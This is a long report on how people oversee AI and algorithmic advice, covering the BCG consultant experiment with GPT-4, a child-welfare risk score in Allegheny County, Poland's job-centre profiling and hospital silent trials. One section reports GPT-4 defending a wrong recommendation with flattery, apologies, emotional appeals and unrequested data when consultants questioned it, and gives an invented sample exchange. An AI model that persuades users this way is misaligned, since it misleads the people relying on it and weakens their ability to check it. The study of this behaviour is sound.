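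About half of the consultants planned a new shoe for a neglected market, answering 18 questions that ran from first ideas to a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts on this task. The other half advised the chief executive of a fictional company on which of its three brands had the most potential. They had notes of interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet that looked complete, but details in the notes changed what the figures meant. The researchers adjusted this case through several pretests until GPT-4, given the instructions and all the material, picked the wrong brand.

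| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality of answers (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: questions answered | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brands: chose the right brand | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brands: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brands: how well argued the memo was (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe task, GPT-4 raised quality by about 32 per cent on average, and consultants worked about a quarter faster. The weaker half of the consultants gained more. Co-author Ethan Mollick's newsletter, One Useful Thing, puts the quality gain at 40 per cent, a figure from the 2023 results. The measured gain also depends on who grades the work and what they grade. Design students who rated single shoe ideas for creativity found a gain of 12 to 14 per cent, but some of the same students found 36 to 39 per cent when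 they graded the answers to all 18 questions.

On the brands case, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. Graders who did not know the answer still thought their memos read better. A wrong memo written with GPT-4 scored roughly 7 out of 10, and a right memo written without it scored about 6, so a partner who judged the advice by how well it was argued would have preferred the wrong advice.

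The training seems to have made consultants less accurate on this case. Trained consultants finished about five minutes sooner than those who had GPT-4 without training, but were right 60 per cent of the time instead of 71. If training had no effect on accuracy, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twelve, so the result is suggestive at best. But a course on getting more out of a model doesn't necessarily teach people when to doubt it, and a firm could easily test the two skills separately.

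These figures describe GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect newer models to be capable of more tasks. A current model might well notice the details in the interview notes. The 19 points also don't estimate how often AI misleads consultants, because the researchers used only one case and looked for one that would mislead them.

Evidence on newer models doing similar work is patchier. Fortune (2026) reports that research led by Esade, a business school in Barcelona, found that various language models tended to answer a workplace problem with fashionable advice instead of advice that fitted the situation. This resembles the mistake on the brands case, but the research covers only the models' answers, not how consultants would use them. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2026) covers two experiments with 3,750 participants. On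 the task with a clear goal, about half of the improvement from a model upgrade came from users changing their prompts. A firm that upgrades its model therefore can't rely on the supplier's test results and should repeat its own trial with staff.

### Three ways of using the same tool

BCG's platform kept a timestamped record of each consultant's prompts and GPT-4's answers. Steven Randazzo of Warwick Business School and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, used nearly 5,000 of these interactions and follow-up interviews to study how 244 consultants had worked on the brands case. Their working paper, *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* (2025), sorts the consultants into three groups by how they used AI.

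*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) sorts the consultants by who chose what needed doing and who worked out how to do it. The shares in the table add up to 101 per cent because of rounding.

| | Cyborgs | Centaurs | Self-automators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way of working | Continuous joint work | Separate parts | Whole task handed over |
| Share of consultants | 60% | 14% | 27% |
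| What to do | Consultant | Consultant | AI |
| How to do it | Largely AI | Consultant | AI |
| Accuracy | Below centaurs | Highest | Below centaurs |
| Persuasiveness of memo | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Skill gained | Using AI | Consulting | Neither |

Cyborgs conversed with GPT-4 throughout the job. They split the case into steps, gave the model a role, added data and had it redo the analysis, and objected when an answer contradicted their view. Centaurs asked for specific help and did the core analysis themselves. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a consultant who asked how to calculate an industry's growth rate from 2013 to 2017, then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators pasted all the material into one or two prompts. Among self-automators, 44 per cent (about one in eight of all the consultants) changed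 nothing in the output, and the rest made only superficial edits.

No consultant used the one remaining combination, in which the AI chooses the tasks and the human works out alone how to do them. The tool had the same screen and functions for everyone, so a scale that classifies modes by the designer's settings would have grouped all 244 consultants together.

The centaurs' lead in accuracy doesn't by itself establish that dividing the work was better than not using GPT-4, at least on a case built to mislead it. The number 244 matches the combined size of the two groups that had GPT-4 on the brands case (125 with training and 119 without), and about 65 per cent of those consultants were right. If they are the same people, about 34 were centaurs. Even if all the centaurs were right, the other two modes together were right about 60 per cent of the time. For the centaurs to beat the consultants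 who had no AI, at least 29 of the 34 had to be right.

The consultants also chose their own modes. A careful person may be more likely both to do the analysis herself and to read the interview notes to the end. Walsh writes in *3 ways to use AI*, an article for MIT's business school, that interviews with centaurs suggested they were partly trying to avoid relying on AI too much. If caution led centaurs both to choose their mode and to be more accurate, requiring a self-automator to work like a centaur might not make her as accurate as one.

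Candelon and colleagues write that participants were not given different instructions for working with the AI, but if the 244 participants are the consultants from the experiment, about half had seen training material on prompting. The training may have encouraged some of them to hand more work to the AI, which would fit the trained group's faster work and lower accuracy. Comparing the shares of the three modes in the trained and untrained groups would show whether it did. Because the researchers assigned the training at random, the consultants' own caution could not explain a difference.

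The findings on skill are the most tentative. Centaurs learnt about unfamiliar industries and methods by asking about them. Cyborgs learnt how to get more out of GPT-4 and when to object. Candelon and colleagues say cyborgs maintained their consulting skills, while Walsh says they gained little consulting skill. Both could be true. But the brands case took most people only about half an hour, so the prompts and interviews can show what consultants had a chance to learn, but a later test without AI would be needed to show what they had kept. A lasting loss of skill, which researchers have looked for in doctors, would take much longer to appear.

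### Questioning the model and following it anyway

Some of the cyborgs accepted wrong answers after asking GPT-4 to check its own work, although the cyborgs' habits of asking for reasons and pointing out contradictions look like good oversight. A companion study, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, looks at 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's output on the brands case. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes replies that became more insistent as consultants pressed harder.

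At first GPT-4 supported its original conclusion with added statistics and other information. If the consultant persisted, its replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further questions, its replies mixed claims to credibility, logical argument and appeals to the consultant's feelings. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model produced large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had requested.

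The following exchange is invented, apart from two short phrases that the study quotes from GPT-4. A consultant has drafted a memo recommending Brand A, whose sales grew fastest. She remembers a store manager saying in an interview that most of this growth came from one clearance sale, and she asks the AI whether that matters. It begins its reply with "You are correct in your assessment", gives growth rates for all three brands to one decimal place, and recommends Brand A. She asks where the clearance sale is in these figures. The AI begins with "I apologize for the confusion", praises her close reading, adds market sizes and profit margins, and recommends Brand A again. She asks once more whether the growth will last. The AI replies that "we" have now looked at the question from every side and can take Brand A to the chief executive with confidence. She sends the memo after ten minutes of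 checking and three pages of analysis.

She questioned the system three times, but none of its answers contained new evidence about the sale. Suppose GPT-4 defends its recommendation nine times out of ten, whether the recommendation is right or wrong. Its defence then doesn't help her tell which it is. If she thought beforehand that Brand A had a 60 per cent chance of being the right choice, she should still think so afterwards. If she now thinks 80 per cent, the tone and length of the replies have swayed her. To learn anything, she needs a check that would come out differently if the recommendation were wrong, such as removing the clearance sale from the spreadsheet and recalculating the growth herself.

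It is harder to say how often this happened. Walsh's article gives a total of 4,339 prompts, but that probably includes other people's, since it would mean about 60 for each of the 72 consultants, or two a minute for half an hour. More importantly, the researchers observed the persuasion but didn't vary it. To find out how many consultants it misled, they would have had to give some of them the same answers in a neutral tone and compare how many in each group chose the right brand.

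Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the case has a correct answer. He notes that a business student might also defend an answer against a professor. His doubt about the case is hard to reconcile with the results, since 84 per cent of the consultants without AI chose the same brand. But the model's age does limit the finding, because a newer model may change its answer more readily when a user objects. That would not make it a better check if it responded the same way to good and bad objections.

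About two thirds of the consultants who had GPT-4 still chose the right brand, so Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, goes too far in Walsh's article by concluding that the whole human-in-the-loop architecture "is compromised". The article's more modest practical advice is that staff should check facts outside the chat and ask the model for neutral answers, and that companies can run "judge agents", AI systems that criticise the output of other AI systems. A judge agent might miss the clearance sale for the same reason the first model did, so before relying on one, a firm should plant a few errors of this kind and see whether the agent reports them.

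### What a pilot has to record

More than a quarter of the consultants handed over the whole task, even though they knew that researchers were watching and that their evaluation depended on the task. Lifshitz expects the share to be higher in many ordinary offices. A firm that tells its staff to do the analysis themselves and use AI only for support should expect some of them not to follow the instruction. If the firm then reports that "AI support" lowered accuracy, it may have measured the effect of pasting everything into one prompt.

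Candelon and colleagues warn against judging engagement by edit rates or acceptance rates. A consultant who accepts the first draft and one who accepts a draft after thirty rounds of argument both submit the AI's last version unchanged. Counting prompts isn't enough either, because a centaur who asks for one formula and then works in Excel for half an hour leaves as short a log as a self-automator. The firm needs to see what staff typed or pasted, when they opened the source files, and how the final text differs from the AI's output. It should also interview some staff, since a log can't show what a person worked out on paper.

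Even a complete log covers only the tool the firm provides, so a consultant who uses the chatbot on her phone instead will look like someone who uses no AI. Staff are more likely to stay on the official tool, and to use it as they normally would, if the firm tells them what it records and keeps the logs out of performance reviews.

A firm would have to assign modes at random to find out which works best. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025) experimentally compares human-led and model-led interaction for work that people and AI create together. A consultancy would have difficulty getting people to keep to their assigned mode. Suppose working like a centaur raises accuracy from 65 to 85 per cent, but only half of those told to do it comply. The instructed group then averages 75 per cent, and the firm sees a gain of 10 points instead of 20. For an 80 per cent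 chance of detecting the gain, it would need about 330 people in each group, compared with about 70 if everyone complied.

The firm should compare everyone as assigned, then use the logs to see how many complied. Counting only those who complied would bring back the original problem, because people who follow the instruction may be the careful ones. If the gain is small and few complied, the firm could change the tool to make the intended mode easier to follow, for example by having it ask for the consultant's own analysis before it offers one. If the gain is small and most complied, the mode itself probably adds little.

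### When handing over is a sound choice

By calling the third mode "abdicated" co-creation, Randazzo and colleagues prejudge whether it was a good idea. A self-automator could reply that she made an ordinary management decision. Consultancy partners hand analysis to junior staff every day and are still considered in charge. The Digital Data Design Institute accepts that handing over a whole task may be efficient for routine work, under a tight deadline, or where the AI is clearly capable. Lifshitz would allow it for repetitive, low-risk tasks, but not for advising a chief executive on an investment.

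The experiment partly supports this objection. A consultant who pasted the shoe questions into GPT-4 would probably have done well, because the researchers had chosen questions it could answer from simple prompts. Doing the same with the brands case would have given her the wrong brand. Whether it made sense to hand over a task depended on how well the model could do it, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues stress that consultants could not easily tell which tasks were beyond it.

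A consultant decides whether to hand a case to the model and which brand to recommend, and she can be in charge of one decision without the other. Suppose she has checked fifty similar cases and found the model right in 48, and she knows that people working alone get about 84 per cent right and take 38 minutes. If she hands over the next case, that choice reflects her own judgement and is probably correct. The brand she recommends doesn't reflect her judgement, because she would have sent whatever the model produced. A firm may accept that for small decisions, but it should not then tell a client that a consultant has reviewed the recommendation.

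Without those fifty cases, the comparison with a partner and a junior colleague is weaker. The partner has seen the junior's earlier work and usually reads the new work before it goes out. Consultants in 2023 had used GPT-4 for a few months at most, and those who changed nothing in its output are unlikely to have reviewed it closely.

A pilot can test whether staff choose well what to delegate to AI. The firm gives each person twenty short cases, ten that the model gets right and ten that it gets wrong, and records which ones they delegate. If someone delegates six of the cases the model gets right and two of those it gets wrong, three quarters of the delegated cases come back right. That share falls to half if she delegates four of each, which means her choices are unrelated to the model's ability. The BCG experiment could not show this, since each consultant worked on either the shoe or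 the brands. Katherine Kellogg, another of the researchers, suggests in Walsh's article on the three modes that companies let new employees experiment with AI during their induction and give them feedback on the results. The firm could use the twenty cases for this too, if it shows people afterwards which ones the model got wrong.

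## Caseworkers allowed to overrule a risk score

The consultants in the BCG experiment could choose to work without GPT-4, but caseworkers in public services often can't avoid their system, because it scores nearly all the cases that reach them. This was true at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania and at the Polish job centres, though staff at both had the formal right to overrule the score. The American staff overruled their system in about a third of the cases it marked as most serious. The Polish clerks did so in fewer than one case in 25, and by one count in fewer than one in 100. These rates alone don't show which group had more real authority.

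### The score on the hotline screen

People in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, call a hotline when they suspect child abuse or neglect. A call screener decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means a social worker visits the family. The rules require a visit for some allegations, such as sexual abuse, and leave the rest to the screener. She has the caller's account and access to hundreds of items of public data about the family, far more than she can use systematically on every call.

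Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has condensed these data into a score from 1 to 20. One statistical model estimates how likely the authorities are to later remove the child from home, and another estimates how likely someone is to report the child again. The screener sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the report. A 17 could mean that a toddler is at high risk of removal or that her older brother is likely to be reported again.

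If any child has a removal risk score of 18 or more, the screen marks the report as a "mandatory screen-in". The screener can still close it, but only with a supervisor's approval.

According to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county began a competitive procurement for the system in 2014 and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. In 2015, before the launch, it began commissioning outside evaluations, one of how staff adopted the tool and one of its effects on accuracy, workload and disparities between groups. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), researchers Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill analysed the ethics of the tool before staff used it. They found it ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the earlier approaches. Despite this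 preparation, the tool ran for some time with a fault that nobody had noticed.

### What screeners did with wrong scores

The fault was in the live connection to the county's databases, which sometimes returned a zero when the records contained another value, so a family's earlier contact with child services could be counted as none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores shown on screen. Most were the same or very close, but some were far off. The fault meant that staff saw wrong scores for real children, which researchers could not ethically have arranged on purpose.

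The analysis covered 11,802 reports from the 19 months before the launch and the 17 months after it, excluding those on which screeners had no choice.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All, both before and after the launch | about 45% |
| Correct score in the mandatory range, before the launch | 58% |
| Correct score in the mandatory range, after the launch | 71% |
| Marked mandatory on the screen | 66% |
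| Marked mandatory on the screen by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 on the screen, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 on the screen, correct score the same or lower | around 30% |

The number of investigations stayed the same, probably because staffing limits how many the agency can do, but screeners now chose more of the high-scoring reports. The rise from 58 to 71 per cent shows that the tool had some influence. The starting figure of 58 per cent also shows that screeners would have agreed with most of the tool's mandatory marks anyway, so their agreement doesn't measure how far they followed it.

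Screeners investigated reports whose displayed score was too low about twice as often as other reports with the same displayed score. If they had followed the screen alone, the last two rows of the table would be equal. Reports that belonged in the mandatory range had about the same chance of an investigation whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. What social workers found on their visits supported these choices. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

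Screeners were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Below the top range, an inflated score made no clear difference to how often they investigated. In the top range, they overruled wrong marks more often than right ones, but still investigated 57 per cent of the reports marked by mistake. It is unclear how many of those families would have had a visit without the mark. Scores that are too low may be easier to correct because a screener can see in the file an old investigation that the score missed, whereas doubting an inflated score means noticing that something is absent.

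The method could make the screeners look better than they were. Some recalculated scores differed because the case itself had changed, for example because the authorities had since identified a different perpetrator. If an investigation turned up an adult with a criminal record, the recalculated score would rise, and the screener would appear to have spotted a risk that the tool missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected such changes to matter much less than the false zeros, but their results combine the two.

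The screeners also seem to have compensated for the fault without detecting it. A screener who reads that a family has been investigated three times before may send a social worker whether the score is 5 or 15, without asking why it is 5. She is in charge of that decision, but the next family still gets a wrong score. Finding the fault was a job for someone who compared many cases, which is the second layer of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe.

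De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why the screeners did so well. They could still consult the call and the original records, and they had learnt the job before the score was introduced. People hired later might not read the records in the same way, and the French engine inspectors had the same fear about newcomers. The tool also didn't explain its scores. A list of the data behind each score might have exposed the false zeros, or persuaded screeners that they no longer needed to open the file.

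### Why screeners disagreed with the score

A third of the mandatory marks were overruled, but that does not mean a third were wrong, because a screener can have good reasons to depart from a correct score. The county now describes the score as the likelihood that a child will come to harm within two years, but the caller may be describing something that is happening tonight. In a study published in 2022, Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed the county's screeners and found that this difference in aims was one source of disagreement. Screeners also relied on details of the call that the tool did not have, and they felt pressure from the organisation over how they used the score.

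These disagreements affected who came under investigation. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises a 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, which found that the tool's decisions alone would have been racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overruling it. The earlier data from the display fault fit this finding only loosely. After the launch, screeners investigated slightly fewer reports about Black children and slightly more about white children, but these changes can't be traced to overrides.

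Sometimes a tool makes staff's decisions fairer, rather than the other way around. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations among children with low scores. The workers may have held a stereotype about these children that the score contradicted. To find out whether its staff or its tool is fairer, an agency has to compare the decisions staff make with the score, the decisions they make without it, and the decisions the score alone would have produced.

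Allegheny County still describes the tool as part of its screening work and has advised other authorities that are considering similar ones.

### Three profiles for the unemployed

In 2014 Poland's labour ministry had job centres sort unemployed people into three profiles. Money for training and subsidised jobs was short, and the ministry wanted the roughly 340 local offices to distribute it by the same criteria. Central authorities promoted the profiling tool as a guarantee of transparency and uniform treatment, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, although the law did not set out how it worked. The ministry kept the scoring formula secret until a court treated it as public information.

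The software used 24 items. Eight, including age, sex and disability, came from the person's registration. A clerk filled in the other sixteen during an interview by choosing from fixed lists, so whatever the person said kept them from working had to be recorded as one of 22 "main obstacles". The software gave each answer up to eight points and added up the points on two scales, distance from the labour market and readiness to work. Fixed limits on these scales determined the person's profile. The table shows the shares that HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reported in 2018.

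| Profile | Intended for | What it opened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work quickly | Job offers and, where justified, some other help | 2% |
| II | People who needed support | The full range, including training, work placements and subsidised jobs | 65% |
| III | People far from the labour market | Special programmes, which were scarce | 33% |

A person in the third profile had no right to the regular programmes, even if his job centre offered one that would have suited him. He could ask for a new profile, but the law provided no separate appeal. If he refused profiling altogether, he lost his unemployed status and the free health insurance that came with it. Some people wanted the third profile because the office would then leave them alone. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, reports that the questionnaire began to circulate online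 and that these people gave the answers that would put them in it.

The clerk had the last word. She could accept the software's profile with no further explanation, or choose another and justify it.

### Why clerks changed so few profiles

Early statistics showed that clerks overruled the software in just under one case in 100, according to *Poland*, an article on the website of AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts the share of corrected profiles below 4 per cent. Either figure would be reasonable if the profiles were nearly always right.

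But "right" had no clear meaning. The law required help suited to the person's needs, but the ministry did no statistical analysis of what people needed or how likely they were to find work. It adjusted the formula so that about 20 per cent of people would fall into the first profile, 60 per cent into the second and 20 per cent into the third. It later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 per cent, and its own documents show that it expected this to affect hundreds of thousands of people. A clerk could not check a profile against the facts, because the profile depended partly on a budget.

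The answers used in the formula were also doubtful. Willingness to work without a contract, which is illegal in Poland, counted as a good attitude. Flaszyńska reports the Supreme Audit Office's finding that people in most of the offices it inspected had trouble understanding some of the questions, which could put them in the wrong profile. AlgorithmWatch adds that the auditors thought the system could discriminate, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile.

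The job centres were unhappy with the scheme. In a ministry survey of 327 offices in 2016, 44.6 per cent said that profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80.1 per cent wanted the rules changed. But 87.8 per cent also objected to the list of help allowed under each profile, which weakens the survey as evidence against the profiles themselves. A clerk could agree that a man was far from the labour market and still think it absurd that he couldn't take a training course. Since overruling the profile would have been one way to get him the course, satisfaction doesn't easily explain why clerks so rarely overruled profiles.

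AlgorithmWatch gives lack of time as the main reason clerks left profiles unchanged, and fear of supervisors, in case someone later questioned the decision, as another. The software made both problems worse because clerks had to justify a profile only if they changed it. Allegheny's rule also made overrides harder, but it may have mattered that a supervisor who approves the closing of a report shares responsibility for it, while a Polish clerk who changed a profile had her own written reasons on file.

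Some clerks probably just deferred to the computer. In many places its result decided the outcome, while in others clerks treated it as one part of a broader assessment. A single national rate doesn't show this variation. *How Context Matters* criticises earlier research for explaining over-reliance mostly by people's mental limitations, and finds that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all influenced how the Polish staff oversaw the system.

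Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that clerks also sometimes chose questionnaire answers to get the profile they wanted, which the override rate doesn't capture. Suppose a clerk thinks a woman needs a work placement but expects the software to put her in the third profile. The clerk could record a slightly more hopeful answer about the woman's readiness to work, get the second profile and accept it. The log would record this as agreement with the software, even though the clerk had decided the case.

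This makes the clerks less passive than the figures suggest, but it isn't a reliable safeguard. Nobody can review a decision hidden in a questionnaire answer, and a clerk could use the same method to get rid of someone who was hard to place. Offices had a motive to do so because staff received bonuses when a high share of the people they helped found work.

Given the evidence, accuracy is the least convincing of these explanations. But nobody recorded which profile the clerks would have chosen without the software, so the evidence doesn't show how much of the low rate came from haste, fear, deference or adjusted answers.

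### How the Polish scheme ended

Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the scheme before the constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny. The court's unanimous judgment of June 2018, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), struck down the provision that let the minister set the profiling rules by regulation, because rules on the use of personal data had to be in an act of parliament. The court let the provision stay in force for another twelve months and found that the lack of a separate appeal was constitutional.

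Parliament could in principle have satisfied the court by writing the same questions into a statute and keeping the same division of work, because the ruling did not rest on how rarely clerks used their right to overrule the scheme. Instead, after the ruling and the poor results of the ministry's evaluation, Parliament abolished profiling from June 2019. The questionnaire remained as an optional aid, with room for answers in the person's own words. The formula behind its two scales stayed the same, but offices no longer had to produce a score, and they could offer anyone any form of help the law provided.

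### What the pilots could have tested

The ministry ran a trial in 2013, in which 24 job centres tried the questionnaire on almost 6,000 people. The offices commented on the wording, and the ministry used the data to set the limits between profiles. The resulting split between the three profiles was 20–60–20, but by 2018 only 2 per cent of people were in the first. Flaszyńska attributes the change partly to the economic recovery, which left fewer people on the register who could find work without much help.

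With almost the same effort, the trial could have shown how often clerks would overrule the software when they disagreed with it, by having each clerk record her own choice of profile before seeing the software's. Suppose the two had differed for 1,200 of the 6,000 people, and clerks had then changed 60 profiles. The override rate would have been 1 per cent, and the ministry would have known that clerks gave way in 95 per cent of disagreements. If the two had differed for only 70 people, the same 60 changes would have meant that clerks kept to their own choice in about 86 per cent of disagreements.

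To find out why clerks gave way, the ministry could have varied their working conditions at random.

| Possible reason for few overrides | What to try | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The profiles are sound | Have two experienced advisers assess the same people without the software | The advisers agree with each other and with the software |
| Clerks defer to the software | Plant wrong profiles in closed files and allow plenty of time | Clerks accept profiles they would have rejected unaided |
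| Clerks lack time | Give some clerks longer interviews | They overrule more often |
| Clerks fear blame | Require a reason for every profile, or for none | They overrule more often |
| Clerks adjust the answers | Have a second clerk fill in the questionnaire from a recorded interview | The answers differ in ways that change the profile |

Several of these could be true at once. The extra overrides might be bad, so the ministry would also have needed the experienced advisers' assessments to judge them. Comparing whole offices would have kept clerks from passing what they had learnt to colleagues in another group, but a comparison of 24 offices can detect only large differences.

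Checking Allegheny County's models against old records could not reveal the display fault, because the records were correct and the error arose when the software fetched data during a live call. A silent trial of a few weeks on live calls, with someone comparing the fetched data with each family's actual file, would probably have exposed the false zeros before any screener saw a score.

The county could then have tested screeners on closed reports with scores that were deliberately too high or too low. Including new recruits would have shown whether the skill depended on having learnt the job without the tool. Half of the screeners could also have seen the data behind each score, to see whether this helped them notice errors or discouraged them from opening the file. The test could not use live calls, because a score that is too low could leave a child in danger. But De-Arteaga and colleagues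 point out that screeners may behave differently when the report is hypothetical, so the county would still have to audit a sample of real decisions after the launch.

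## Hospital tests from silent running to randomised trials

The Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto routinely runs the kind of silent trial that could have helped Allegheny County. It tests its own AI models this way after developing them on old records and before doctors use the output with patients. A silent trial tests the model but not how clinicians work with it, because until they see the advice they can't follow it, reject it or stop checking patients' cases for themselves.

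### A kidney model that flagged every scan

Some infants have hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. The swelling may go away by itself, but some children have an obstruction and need an operation. Doctors usually repeat ultrasounds every three to six months for several years and may add tests that involve radiation or a catheter. SickKids developed a model to recognise obstructed kidneys from ultrasound images, hoping to spare some children these tests and operate on others sooner.

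Kwong, Erdman and colleagues tested the model from August to December 2020 (*The silent trial*, 2022). The doctors treated the children as usual, without seeing the model's predictions. A separate team recorded the predictions and later looked up which children had had surgery.

| | Old records | First silent trial | Same scans, new file format | Second silent trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to rank kidneys (0.50 is chance) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
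| Obstructed kidneys flagged | 92% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Other kidneys left unflagged | 69% | 0% | 26% | 52% |

The first row shows the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random obstructed kidney than to a random unobstructed one. In the first silent trial the model flagged every scan as obstructed, so the share of obstructed kidneys it caught would look perfect on its own, even though the model also wrongly flagged every unobstructed one.

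Kwong and colleagues found that the model performed worse mainly because the file format had changed. It was trained on JPEG images, and the new ones were PNG files. The researchers had first suspected a change in the patients, since the new ones were younger and had more obstructions on the right side, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney hardly helped. Saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the model's performance. The researchers then retrained it on both sets of images and tested it on new scans.

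Doctors would soon notice if a model flagged every patient, but they can easily miss a partial failure. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. A check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors could hardly have worked out either figure, because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

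A silent trial can also be too small to answer some questions. When Kwong and colleagues checked whether their final model worked for both sexes, it caught every obstructed kidney in girls, but there were only six such scans. Rare problems may never come up, so *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires teams to deliberately add difficult inputs at this stage, such as images badly distorted by metal.

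It is hard to say how often models fail at this stage. The studies differ so much in their methods and terms that *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of silent trials and other evaluations of finished models, maps the research instead of pooling the results.

### Advice that nobody saw

In the second silent trial, the repaired model flagged about 380 of 711 scans, and about 74 of those showed an obstructed kidney. The model's benefit depends on how doctors respond to flags that are wrong about four times out of five, which the silent trial does not measure. Doctors in one clinic might bring each flagged child back a little earlier, while those in another might stop reading the flags after a month of false alarms and also stop repeating scans for unflagged children. Stopping those repeat scans would be dangerous if the model later got worse.

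The outcome used to check the model's predictions may also become unreliable once doctors see them. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, and they acknowledge that this depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's preferences. While the predictions are hidden, the surgeon's decision is at least independent of the model. Once they are visible, a high score could lead a surgeon to operate, and the operation would then count as evidence that the score was right.

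SickKids asked clinicians, patients and families for their views. The clinicians expected the model to help them identify children who needed surgery, and 68 per cent of the 44 patients and families who answered a questionnaire supported the use of AI in their care. Some of the others worried that AI would replace their contact with the doctor. The hospital used these views to design the screen, but they cannot replace watching what clinicians do.

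### Radiologists with wrong advice

The next step is to show clinicians advice that is sometimes wrong, using old images so that no patient is at risk. In 2023 the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published such an experiment, which Sánchez summarises. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed them a rating for each image that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten AI ratings were all correct, to make the AI credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

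| Radiologists | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong. The AI was simulated, so the results don't measure the quality of any real system. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the rate in clinical use and that nothing depended on the readings. The table also doesn't show how the radiologists would have read the same 12 images without AI. If those images were harder than the rest, automation bias explains only part of the drop.

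*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge. Inexperienced readers called these scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, while very experienced readers stayed at 19. Since the three groups did about equally well without the AI, experience seems to have helped people resist the AI's errors more than it helped them read the scans. However, each group had so few readers that one unusual reader could make a large difference.

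An AI can also mislead by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. The AI had given no advice to reject in these cases, so a hospital that tests only false alarms would not find this problem.

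Newer experiments use language models, which give doctors an argument as well as a mark. Sánchez reports one in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six written cases with a model's suggestions available. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The training evidently didn't fully protect them from the errors, but the experiment can't show whether it helped because there was no untrained group.

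Staff don't always follow AI advice, even when it is correct. In a trial with 50 doctors, those who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent on difficult cases, and those without it scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored 92. That score is out of date because the model is several generations old, but a better model would not by itself make doctors take more of its good advice. The trial didn't establish why the doctors didn't use more of it.

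Researchers also need to be careful about what they count as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion, which would include mistakes the trainee was going to make anyway. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainees why they had changed their minds. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as to say that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the usual reason was trust in the AI. A company could collect the same information by adding one question to the screen, though people don't always know why they changed their minds.

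### The first real patients

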